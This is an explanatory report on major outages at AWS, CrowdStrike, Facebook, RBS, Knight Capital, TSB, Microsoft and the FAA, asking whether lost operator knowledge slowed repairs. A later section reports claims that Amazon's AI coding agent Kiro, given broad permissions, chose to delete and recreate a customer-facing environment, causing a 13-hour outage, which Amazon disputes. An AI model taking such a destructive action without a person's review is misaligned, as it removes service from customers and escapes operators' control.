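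When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It was a metastable failure because the overload outlasted its cause. AWS says it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for the situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied the queues. The manager had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m.

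| Pacific time | What was failing | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's address record | Repaired their tools, then restored the record |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Leases on physical machines | Limited new work and restarted parts of the manager |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Network settings for new servers | Reduced the load so that the backlog could clear |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Health checks on load balancers | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |
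| 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Limits that engineers had set during the repair | Lifted them gradually |

New servers could start again after 5:28 a.m., but a backlog delayed the settings that connect them to the network. The health checks for load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, tested new servers before their settings arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next. The checks then became overloaded, and the automation took whole groups of load-balancing machines out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Almost three hours later, engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy machines returned to service. To fix the problem, the engineers had to understand that the checks were wrongly failing healthy machines.

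Automation also got stuck in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift replaces a machine when its login credentials expire, but it could not start replacements during the outage, which left many customers' systems unavailable partway through the process. Operators finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the first fault. Some Redshift customers in other regions could not run queries for about an hour and a half because a defect made the software look up their accounts in Northern Virginia.

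The address record accounted for only about 18% of the fourteen and a half hours. AWS says the lease system was making no progress, but does not say whether it would have recovered without intervention. Nothing in its account suggests that progress would have resumed without a cut in the load.

### Did departed staff make the outage longer?

Corey Quinn, a cloud-computing expert who writes an AWS newsletter, argued in The Register that the AWS outage reflected a loss of experience. According to The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs*, he reported an exodus of senior engineers and suggested that those who remained did not know the systems in detail. He blamed layoffs, high staff turnover and resentment of Amazon's return-to-office policy. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* also reports that he criticized a lack of veteran know-how during the outage. If he is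 right, lost operator knowledge made a major cloud outage worse.

AWS had cut staff before the outage. *After $100 Million AI Investment Amazon Lays Off Cloud Workers* (Virtualization Review, 2025) quotes a spokesperson confirming in July 2025 that AWS would eliminate some roles in particular teams. *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025) reported a larger cut of about 14,000 corporate jobs on 28 October, eight days after the outage, so that cut cannot have changed who was there to respond.

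Howard gives other reasons for the delay: too many alarms, unreadable identifiers, logs that did not show the order of events, and tools that relied on the broken part. These would have slowed a team of veterans too, although a veteran might have known which alarm to open first. Howard does not say who was on duty that night or how long they had worked on the system. He works for Amazon and was speaking at an Amazon event. Neither he nor AWS attributes the race condition to AI-written code, and the incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, was separate.

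His talk covers only DynamoDB, but experience might have mattered most in the lease collapse. Engineers spent nearly two hours on it before they took the step that worked. Someone who had seen the lease manager jam before might have cut the load sooner, though perhaps nobody at AWS had.

AWS had similar gaps and long outages years before these job cuts. In its report on a 2017 failure of its storage service S3, AWS stated that it had not completely restarted two important subsystems in its larger regions "for many years". AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes how its data-streaming service Kinesis failed in November 2020 after a small addition of capacity. *Outage tales 17 hour AWS Kinesis outage*, a blog post by the disaster-recovery company Arpio, puts that outage at 17 hours, longer than the one in 2025. A long outage is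 therefore weak evidence of missing staff. Quinn's claim looks doubtful for the DynamoDB stage, where the team found the fault within an hour and specific technical obstacles explain much of the remaining delay. The claim remains open for the lease collapse.

AWS probably holds the evidence that would show whether staff departures slowed the repair. Duty rosters would show how experienced the DynamoDB and EC2 responders were compared with those of a year or two earlier. Staff records would show whether the people who built the lease manager had left, and those people could say whether they would have known what to do. AWS's internal review, called a Correction of Error, may record what engineers tried between 2:25 and 4:14 a.m. A broader test would compare many incidents. If departures slow repairs, the teams that lost the most experienced people should now take longer to fix comparable faults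 than they used to, while the teams that kept theirs should not.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a fix that could not reach the machines

Fixing the AWS outage took a few people who understood a complicated system, while the CrowdStrike outage required a very large number of people who could follow simple instructions.

CrowdStrike sells security software to organisations. On Windows, part of this software, called the sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The sensor starts before most other programs so that it can catch malware that tries to start first. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small files that describe new patterns of attack.

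A file that CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 required its sensor to examine 21 pieces of information. The sensor supplied only 20, so it tried to read a twenty-first that did not exist and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the error was not caught before release. The mismatch had been in the software since February, but earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last position, so the sensor never needed to read that item. The automated tests also used wildcards there. The program that checks each file before release approved this one because it was written as if the sensor supplied 21 items. CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group of machines first.

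CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that were offline during that time were safe. Many others had the file on their disks and crashed again each time they restarted, because the sensor loaded early in startup and read the file again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were affected. A corrected file was available online, but a machine had to stay up long enough to download it.

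The first step was therefore to restart the computer and hope that it fetched the corrected file before it crashed. CrowdStrike recommended using a network cable because a wired machine gets online faster than one on Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. Computers with encrypted disks might also ask for a recovery key, which the organisation had to find. For a server in the cloud, an operator could detach its disk, connect the disk to a working server, delete the file there and put the disk back. CrowdStrike also published a video for employees working from home and instructions for making USB drives that would do the repair.

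This work requires almost no tacit knowledge, but it takes many hours. If 8 million machines had each needed 15 minutes of work, the total would have filled a 40-hour week for 50,000 people. The 15 minutes is an invented figure, and some machines recovered after a restart, so the true total may be quite different. Customers' own IT staff presumably did most of the work, since CrowdStrike's engineers could not visit every computer.

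CrowdStrike did not introduce automated repair techniques until 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to a list of known threats, which allowed some crashing machines with a good connection to recover by themselves. It reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update. These are CrowdStrike's own counts and include machines that never crashed, so the share of broken machines that people had repaired by 24 July must have been lower than 97%.

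CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Criminals exploited the outage by distributing malware disguised as a recovery manual. An organisation that had lost its IT staff would have needed outsiders to make the repair and would have had nobody to judge which instructions were genuine.

### Facebook, October 2021: engineers without access

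During Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, the people with the right knowledge were available but could not reach the equipment. Facebook (2021) published a detailed account the next day. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant only to measure the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network between its data centres, but it disconnected the whole backbone. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a bug.

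Another automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. The rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but this time every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers stopped announcing themselves, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook even though the servers still worked. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, written from outside Facebook, describes the same DNS and routing failures as Facebook does.

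Engineers normally repair the network over the network itself, which was down. The separate emergency connection had also failed, and many of the tools they used to investigate outages stopped working because they needed DNS. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres in person. The buildings are hard to enter by design, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, so it took extra time to activate the procedures for letting engineers in and allowing them to work on the equipment.

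Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees could not enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's account mentions only the security at the data centres, so it is unclear how much the badge failure delayed the repair. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta engineer, says the outage lasted about six hours.

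After Facebook's engineers reconnected the backbone, they still had to restore traffic gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the services again. Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, reports the same concern from a University of New Hampshire researcher, who asked users not to keep checking apps while a cloud provider was recovering. Facebook's engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually because the company regularly switches off a service, a data centre or a whole region as an exercise, although they had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone.

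Of the three outages, Facebook's comes closest to a loss of operators. Until engineers reached the data centres, Facebook had staff who could diagnose the fault but could not act on the equipment, and the network did not repair itself. The outage also shows that an organisation that wants outsiders to take over in an emergency must arrange physical access and working credentials in advance, because a replacement would have faced the same locked doors without knowing whom to call.

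### What the companies' reports cannot show

The companies that wrote these reports were also responsible for the failures, and they had customers and, in CrowdStrike's case, possible legal claims to consider. Facebook's first statement, on the day of the outage, was so short that The ISP Column (2021) reprinted all of it and called it not "exactly a stellar contribution". Facebook published a detailed version the next day. AWS's report described "unusually high delays" and an "inconsistent state", and Howard later conceded that such phrases had been too ambiguous. Hochstein could not remember anyone from Amazon discussing the details of an incident response in this way before, so most AWS reports probably leave out what the operators found difficult, which matters most here.

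None of the three companies says how experienced its responders were, whether it had to call in people from other teams, or whether the repair depended on one person's knowledge. The reports therefore can't show how many operators a company could lose before a repair failed.

Companies also choose which outages to write about. AWS lists seven such reports between August 2019 and October 2025, about one a year. The list leaves out faults that software repaired or that an engineer noticed and fixed before customers were affected. Howard remarks that customers never see the fix that prevents a future outage. Without a count of the omitted faults, nobody can work out what share of all faults need a person to fix them.

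Operators were present in every case, so we cannot tell from the reports how long the systems would have run without them. Removing the operators would remove some causes of failure as well as the means of repair. The Facebook outage began with an engineer's command and the CrowdStrike outage with a file that the company's staff had written, so neither would have happened that day if nobody had been at work. But Howard says that automation now makes most of the changes to DynamoDB's DNS plans, so the race behind the AWS outage could have happened with nobody there, and it left a record that only people could restore.

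## Outage reports from banks and markets

Regulators who investigate a bank can read its internal papers, so their findings cover some of what companies leave out of their own outage reports. They sometimes record how experienced the staff were and what nobody had written down. But regulators look for broken rules and write mostly about controls and supervision, so an operator's lack of knowledge may appear in their findings only as a missing procedure or an untested change.

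### RBS, June 2012: a reversal that nobody had tested

One central IT department served three retail banks in the Royal Bank of Scotland Group, RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank. NatWest and Ulster Bank shared a batch scheduler, the program that starts the overnight jobs in order, and RBS had its own. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2014), which fined the three banks £42 million, gives the fullest account of how the shared scheduler failed.

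On Sunday 17 June 2012, the IT department replaced Version 1 of the shared scheduler, which could no longer get enough support, with Version 2A, which was Version 2 with a small patch. During the first full run on Monday night, the mainframe used more of its capacity than normal, the system slowed down and several batches failed. In-house experts re-ran the failed batches by typing commands and completed the night's work.

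On Tuesday the department decided to go back to Version 1. It had successfully tested a return from Version 2, but had not tested one from Version 2A. The patch made 2A incompatible with Version 1, so many jobs never appeared in the queue after the reversal. The department also had not tested with a realistic volume of data.

Staff began reloading the jobs by hand. In a letter to members of parliament, quoted in Computerworld's *RBS says UK*, the group's chief executive, Stephen Hester, said staff could not see the record of transactions processed before the failure. They first had to establish where processing had stopped, as with any halted overnight job, but for millions of accounts.

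By Wednesday morning the banking group had largely finished NatWest's batch but not Ulster Bank's, which came later in the sequence because of how the group had combined the three banks' technology. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind. Each new batch started before the last one had finished, and the two interfered with each other, adding to the backlog. This resembles a metastable failure, since the backlog kept causing new problems. Unlike a website, which can recover by turning away some visitors, a bank cannot easily refuse to process a day's wages and bills.

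The FCA listed how long each service took to work fully again:

| Days until fully working | RBS | NatWest | Ulster Bank, Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Debit card payments in shops | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Online banking | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Branch counters | unaffected | 9 | 20 |
| International trade and bond processing | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Several RBS services recovered sooner because the bank's accounts ran on a separate scheduler, although it still needed data from the other two banks. Cash machines and card terminals mostly stayed on but checked transactions against wrong balances. To keep cards working, the banks let customers spend up to £200 whatever their balance showed. The FCA counted at least 6.5 million affected customers in the UK, a tenth of the population, and the banks had to correct 7 million accounts.

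### Had offshoring removed the people who knew?

Within days, the trade union Unite blamed the failure on moving IT jobs to India, which the bank quickly denied, according to The Guardian's *How NatWest's IT meltdown developed* (2012). Finextra's *RBS meltdown blamed on Indian IT operative* cited an unnamed source who said that an inexperienced technician had cleared the whole queue while reversing the upgrade. The Register (2012), which had first published this account, stood by it a month later.

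Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators overlook offshoring in RBS IT failure statements* gives some support for the background to this claim. It reports that RBS had moved work on the scheduler from Edinburgh to India to save money. A mainframe contractor had told the magazine in 2009 that he had to train Indian workers to do his job.

Hester wrote that a team in Edinburgh managed and operated the systems concerned. According to Finextra's *In wake of RBS meltdown, MPs warn banks on IT systems*, when MPs asked whether staff savings or outsourcing had contributed, he said only that an independent investigation would look at the effect of cost savings. The FCA's notice does not mention offshoring or where the staff worked.

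The FCA's explanation does not depend on the operator being inexperienced, because Version 2A and Version 1 were incompatible and the reversal would probably have failed whoever carried it out. An insider who saw jobs missing from the queue might easily have concluded that somebody had deleted them. A more experienced team might have insisted on testing the patched version, but none of these sources shows that the bank had lost people who would have done this.

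The FCA also rejected the idea that the group had spent too little. The group was spending more than £1 billion a year maintaining its IT, and its mainframes were less than five years old. The age of the software mattered indirectly, because the department upgraded the scheduler when support for the old version was running out.

The notice contains some evidence of missing knowledge. In 2010, the group's internal auditors examined the procedures for reversing scheduler changes but could not fully test the controls, because nobody had documented the steps taken in earlier reversals. The auditors left this out of their final report, and it is unclear whether they told the IT department. Without that documentation, later staff could not look up what their colleagues had learned from those reversals.

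The FCA also criticised the team responsible for identifying IT risks, which checked the operators' work but did not run the scheduler. More than half of its members had joined in the two years before the failure, and none of its senior managers had a qualification in risk or IT audit. The FCA considered the repair satisfactory because the department brought in extra staff and found inventive ways to speed up the processing. The group's board concluded that "batch processing was taken for granted" while attention went to technology that had already failed and to future developments. That fits Bainbridge's warning about automation that rarely needs help, but the direct cause was an untested change to a scheduler that two banks shared.

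### The Irish bank that did not understand its own processing

Ulster Bank's business in the Republic of Ireland had outsourced its IT to the parent group in 2005. About 600,000 of its customers went without basic banking services over a period of 28 days. The Central Bank of Ireland fined the bank €3.5 million and found that it did not properly understand how the group processed its transactions. The bank also lacked the expertise to resolve the failure in an acceptable time and gave customers incorrect recovery dates.

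This is the closest any regulator came to blaming the 2012 failure on lost knowledge. The people who understood the processing worked for the parent group and were already repairing it, so a better-informed Irish bank might not have recovered much sooner. The Irish bank's ignorance probably did more harm before the failure, when it had not made sure that anyone tested the software properly and had no adequate plan for recovering from such a failure.

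The outage also affected people who banked elsewhere, because they did not receive payments from customers of the three banks. The affected bank in Ireland could not take part in clearing, so the central bank and the national payments organisation arranged for other banks to help. Another clearing bank handled bulk payments such as payrolls and welfare benefits. This arrangement depended on people outside the failed bank who knew whom to call and on another bank with working systems.

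Officials disagreed about the danger to the wider financial system. Andrew Tyrie, chair of the British parliament's Treasury Committee (2012), said that the problems had "threatened to infect the rest of the banking system". Adair Turner, then chair of the financial regulator, told him that the problems posed no immediate risk to the central payment systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2014), which supervises the soundness of British banks, concluded that the failure could have affected financial stability in an extreme case, and fined the three banks £14 million.

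According to the FCA, smaller institutions reach the main payment systems through a few large banks, so when one large bank cannot process payments, the others may have to extend it credit during the day for what it owes them. The 2012 failure delayed many payments but did not bring down another bank.

The RBS group accepted the regulators' findings. Its *Find out more about the progress we have made* (2014) describes four separate batch systems, one for RBS, one for NatWest and two for Ulster Bank, and a "mirror bank" that can process transactions while staff repair the main systems. Both changes loosen the coupling between the banks.

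### Knight Capital, August 2012: code left on the servers

Six weeks after the RBS failure, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

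Knight's order router, called SMARS, received a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter of shares traded to stop it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If it ran again, Power Peg would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

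In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The programmers reused a flag, an on/off setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code, but the technician who installed the update missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required it. The flag now started the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

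The programme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails with the message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The eighth server then sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened but could not quickly trace them, because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to any system that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it ran late when trading was heavy.

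The engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg on them too and made the problem worse.

This is the clearest case of forgotten code among the outages discussed here. Knight's programmers knew that Power Peg was there, since they planned to delete it, but the firm seems to have lost the knowledge that the 2005 change had broken it. On the day of the outage, the engineers removed the new code, apparently without knowing what the flag would then do.

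The SEC does not say whether the people who wrote Power Peg had left, so the record shows lost knowledge but not that departures caused it. The record also shows poor controls. The SEC says a simple double-check could have found the missed server and a test in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Either would have protected Knight even if nobody remembered how Power Peg worked. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

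The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million by the end of the five minutes Google allows an engineer to answer an alarm. Knight had the kind of automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended, but only for some strategies of one trading group. It had nothing similar for the router, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. With nobody at work, the router would presumably have kept sending orders until an exchange or another firm cut it off.

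The damage to other firms was smaller. The prices of 37 stocks each moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so other traders got better or worse prices. The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm the year after the error.

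### TSB, April 2018: a new platform and a long recovery

The trouble at the British bank TSB came from an entirely new platform, not from old code as at Knight. TSB hired SABIS, a subsidiary of its Spanish owner Sabadell, to design, build and test the platform, move the bank's data onto it and run it. TSB moved most of its systems and customer data between 20 and 22 April 2018, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and serious problems appeared soon after the platform went live.

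TSB's IT failure affected every branch and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers (Fitzsimons, 2022, *TSB hit with £48m fine over historic IT fiasco*). The bank did not return to normal until December. According to Finextra, the failure cost TSB £366 million, and its chief executive lost his job. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank a total of £48.65 million after a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

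The regulators traced the technical faults to configuration, capacity and coding. A realistic full-scale rehearsal is meant to catch such faults, especially a lack of capacity. The regulators also found that TSB had managed the risks of outsourcing badly. SABIS built and tested the platform and was going to run it, so TSB needed its own way to judge whether SABIS was ready.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) dates the breaches from December 2015, more than two years before the migration, which places the start of the failure in the planning. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly.

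The regulators mainly found fault with preparation and supervision, and did not blame departed staff or old systems. Nobody had run this platform for TSB's customers before, so the operators could not have learned from experience how it behaved under a full load. The firm that had built it was still there, but TSB took more than seven months to return to normal. By Naur's account, the builders should have understood the program best, so having them available does not guarantee a quick recovery.

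### Google Cloud London, October 2026: one supplier, several banks

Just after 7 a.m. on 20 October 2026, one of Google Cloud's three London zones failed. A zone is a group of computers that a provider keeps separate so that one can fail without the others. Google blamed a "power event". ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives the length as roughly eight hours, counting to 3 p.m., when Google had the problem under control. Services came back about an hour later, and Google reported at 6 p.m. that it had restored them for most customers.

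Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Customers of HSBC and of three banks in the Lloyds group also reported problems, and some could not log in. The outage interrupted the video system that courts in England and Wales use for remote hearings.

ITPro published its account before Google had released a full analysis. The account does not explain what caused the power event, how much of the repair Google's staff did by hand or whether any automation failed, so it provides no evidence for or against lost knowledge. It does show that several banks depended on the same supplier.

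It is less clear why losing one zone out of three stopped Revolut's payments. With enough working capacity in the other two zones, the bank should have been able to continue. Revolut may have kept some essential part in the failed zone, or its switch to another zone may have gone wrong. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many firms know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. A firm whose suppliers share that infrastructure still depends on a single system. Some of the other experts ITPro quotes run rival hosting companies, so they have a commercial reason to recommend using more than one provider.

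The FCA and the PRA asked Google for more information, which they can do because Google is on the list of suppliers considered critical to British finance. The banks' own records would be at least as useful because they would show whether each bank had ever practised running without that zone.

The banks in London had trouble at the same time because they rented from the same provider, not because they brought each other down. In 2012, the trouble began inside one banking group and reached others through missing payments. Ireland could then send payrolls through another bank because that bank's systems did not depend on the broken scheduler. If a cloud provider lost its operators, the banks that might otherwise help could be renting from the same provider.

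## Outages in which AI played a part

None of the companies or regulators that explained the outages described so far blamed an AI system, but people have given explanations involving AI for other outages. Amazon employees say AI agents interrupted some of the company's services by changing live systems, which Amazon disputes. After a run of American outages in November 2026, people close to the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) blamed staff who were rushing to fix security flaws that AI models had found.

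### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the system for 13 hours. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. An environment is the servers and settings a program runs on, so deleting it stops the program until a person or a tool builds a new one.

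Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It wrote that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence, saying the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

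The two accounts are compatible. The permissions limited what Kiro could delete, and if the four people are right, Kiro made a bad choice within those limits. An engineer with the same permissions could have made it too, although one who knew the service would probably have expected the deletion to take it offline. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

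Employees also described a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". It had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may be describing the same event differently.

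Amazon's managers set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro among staff and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). More use would produce more incidents involving AI even if the tools were no more error-prone than people, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they are more error-prone. A fair test would compare failures per thousand changes with and without AI, but neither Amazon nor its employees have offered those figures.

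Databases of AI incidents don't settle the matter either. The OECD's entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, which an AI system wrote, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", but the people who spoke to the Financial Times said engineers had allowed them.

### Amazon's senior engineers have to sign off

In early March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The company blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). Its e-commerce business then called a large group of engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other things. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards,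 according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

The note is better evidence than the Kiro story, because Amazon staff wrote it for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's part, but it is vague. AI tools had a part in only some of the incidents, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. It is unclear which ones the engineers discussed, or whether the checkout failure was among them.

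Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The rule means that someone with operator knowledge again reviews these changes before they reach the live system. It also gives senior engineers more to read, and waits grow quickly once a review team nears its limit, as the earlier queue calculation shows. PC Gamer points out that Amazon wants this extra oversight from a smaller workforce. If senior engineers start approving changes without reading them closely, the rule will no longer work as a check.

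### Six outages in six days

The second way AI may cause outages came to public attention between 12 and 17 November 2026, when several large American organisations had trouble. The organisations or officials gave the causes below.

| Date | Organisation | What went wrong | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | A hidden software defect, exposed by heavy traffic |
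| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radio and radar links for air traffic control | Incompatible network equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Posting of transactions | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage, with no detail on the cause |
| 16 or 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |
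| Same week | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | Unclear |

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions Apple's outage but gives no date or cause. Sources disagree about whether the NSA's trouble began on Monday or Tuesday. Microsoft and the FAA's contractor have since explained their failures in more detail, and neither explanation involves AI.

### Microsoft: a July fix that failed in November

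According to Microsoft's final report, published on 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), the failure began in the gateway servers that handle incoming connections to Exchange Online, the company's email service. In July, Microsoft had changed the software on these servers to fix an earlier problem and introduced a defect. Under certain loads, parts of the program waited for the same lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The changed software had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

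International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives the sequence on 12 November:

1. At 1:07 a.m. UTC, a routing fault in the eastern United States made requests from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, time out. Automation moved the Teams traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online.
2. Fifteen hours later, North American demand reached its daily peak while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
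3. The combination exposed the defect, and servers stopped responding.
4. Automation sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which failed in turn. More than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive at the worst point.
5. When North America ran out of capacity, automation sent the traffic to other regions and took the failure with it.

Moving traffic away from broken servers makes sense when only a few break, but it spreads the damage when the traffic itself is breaking them. Facebook's DNS rule backfired in a similar way. Microsoft normally divides its network to contain failures, but a separate problem stopped those divisions from working.

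Engineers, not automation, ended the outage. By 19:20 UTC, three hours after it began, Microsoft's engineers had worked out that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a traffic spike, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Servers they brought back received all the waiting traffic at once and failed again, which made this a metastable failure. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* explains that the usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made months earlier. Engineers had to write an update, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

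Internal memos that Reuters reviewed describe large numbers of staff struggling to coordinate. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. Amanda Silver, a corporate vice-president, called the situation a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. Another executive said the component had built up roughly ten years of "acceptable failures". Presumably none of them was serious enough to force a redesign.

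Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The timeline also suggests that the patch was not rushed, since the July change spread over several weeks through the company's normal staged release without anyone noticing a problem. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores. More time would not have helped unless the tests had also been more realistic.

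That makes one of Microsoft's responses look risky. Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, wants urgent security fixes released safely worldwide within an hour of detection. In a separate incident, one such fix had taken five to six days. A quicker release closes security holes sooner, but it leaves less time to notice a defect before every server has it.

The outage affected organisations that had no part in running Microsoft's servers. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and staff used paper patient records. This fallback works only where staff still have the forms and know how to use them.

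### The FAA: a routine replacement

On 13 November, the FAA stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States. The fault began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The fault destabilised the radio and radar links at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

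MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that before the ground stop, L3Harris, the contractor that operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work appeared to set off a fault in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. L3Harris stabilised the network by cutting off the two sites. The FAA switched off a broadcasting function on the routers that had started the connection attempts, and on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

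L3Harris (2026) announced on 30 November that two types of router had been incompatible and that the change from copper to fibre had made this worse. It asked the manufacturer for a software change. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had blamed a device from Juniper Networks, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The company disputes this, saying the device worked as configured and was not a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris has not explained why 68 devices of the same model were already running without this problem.

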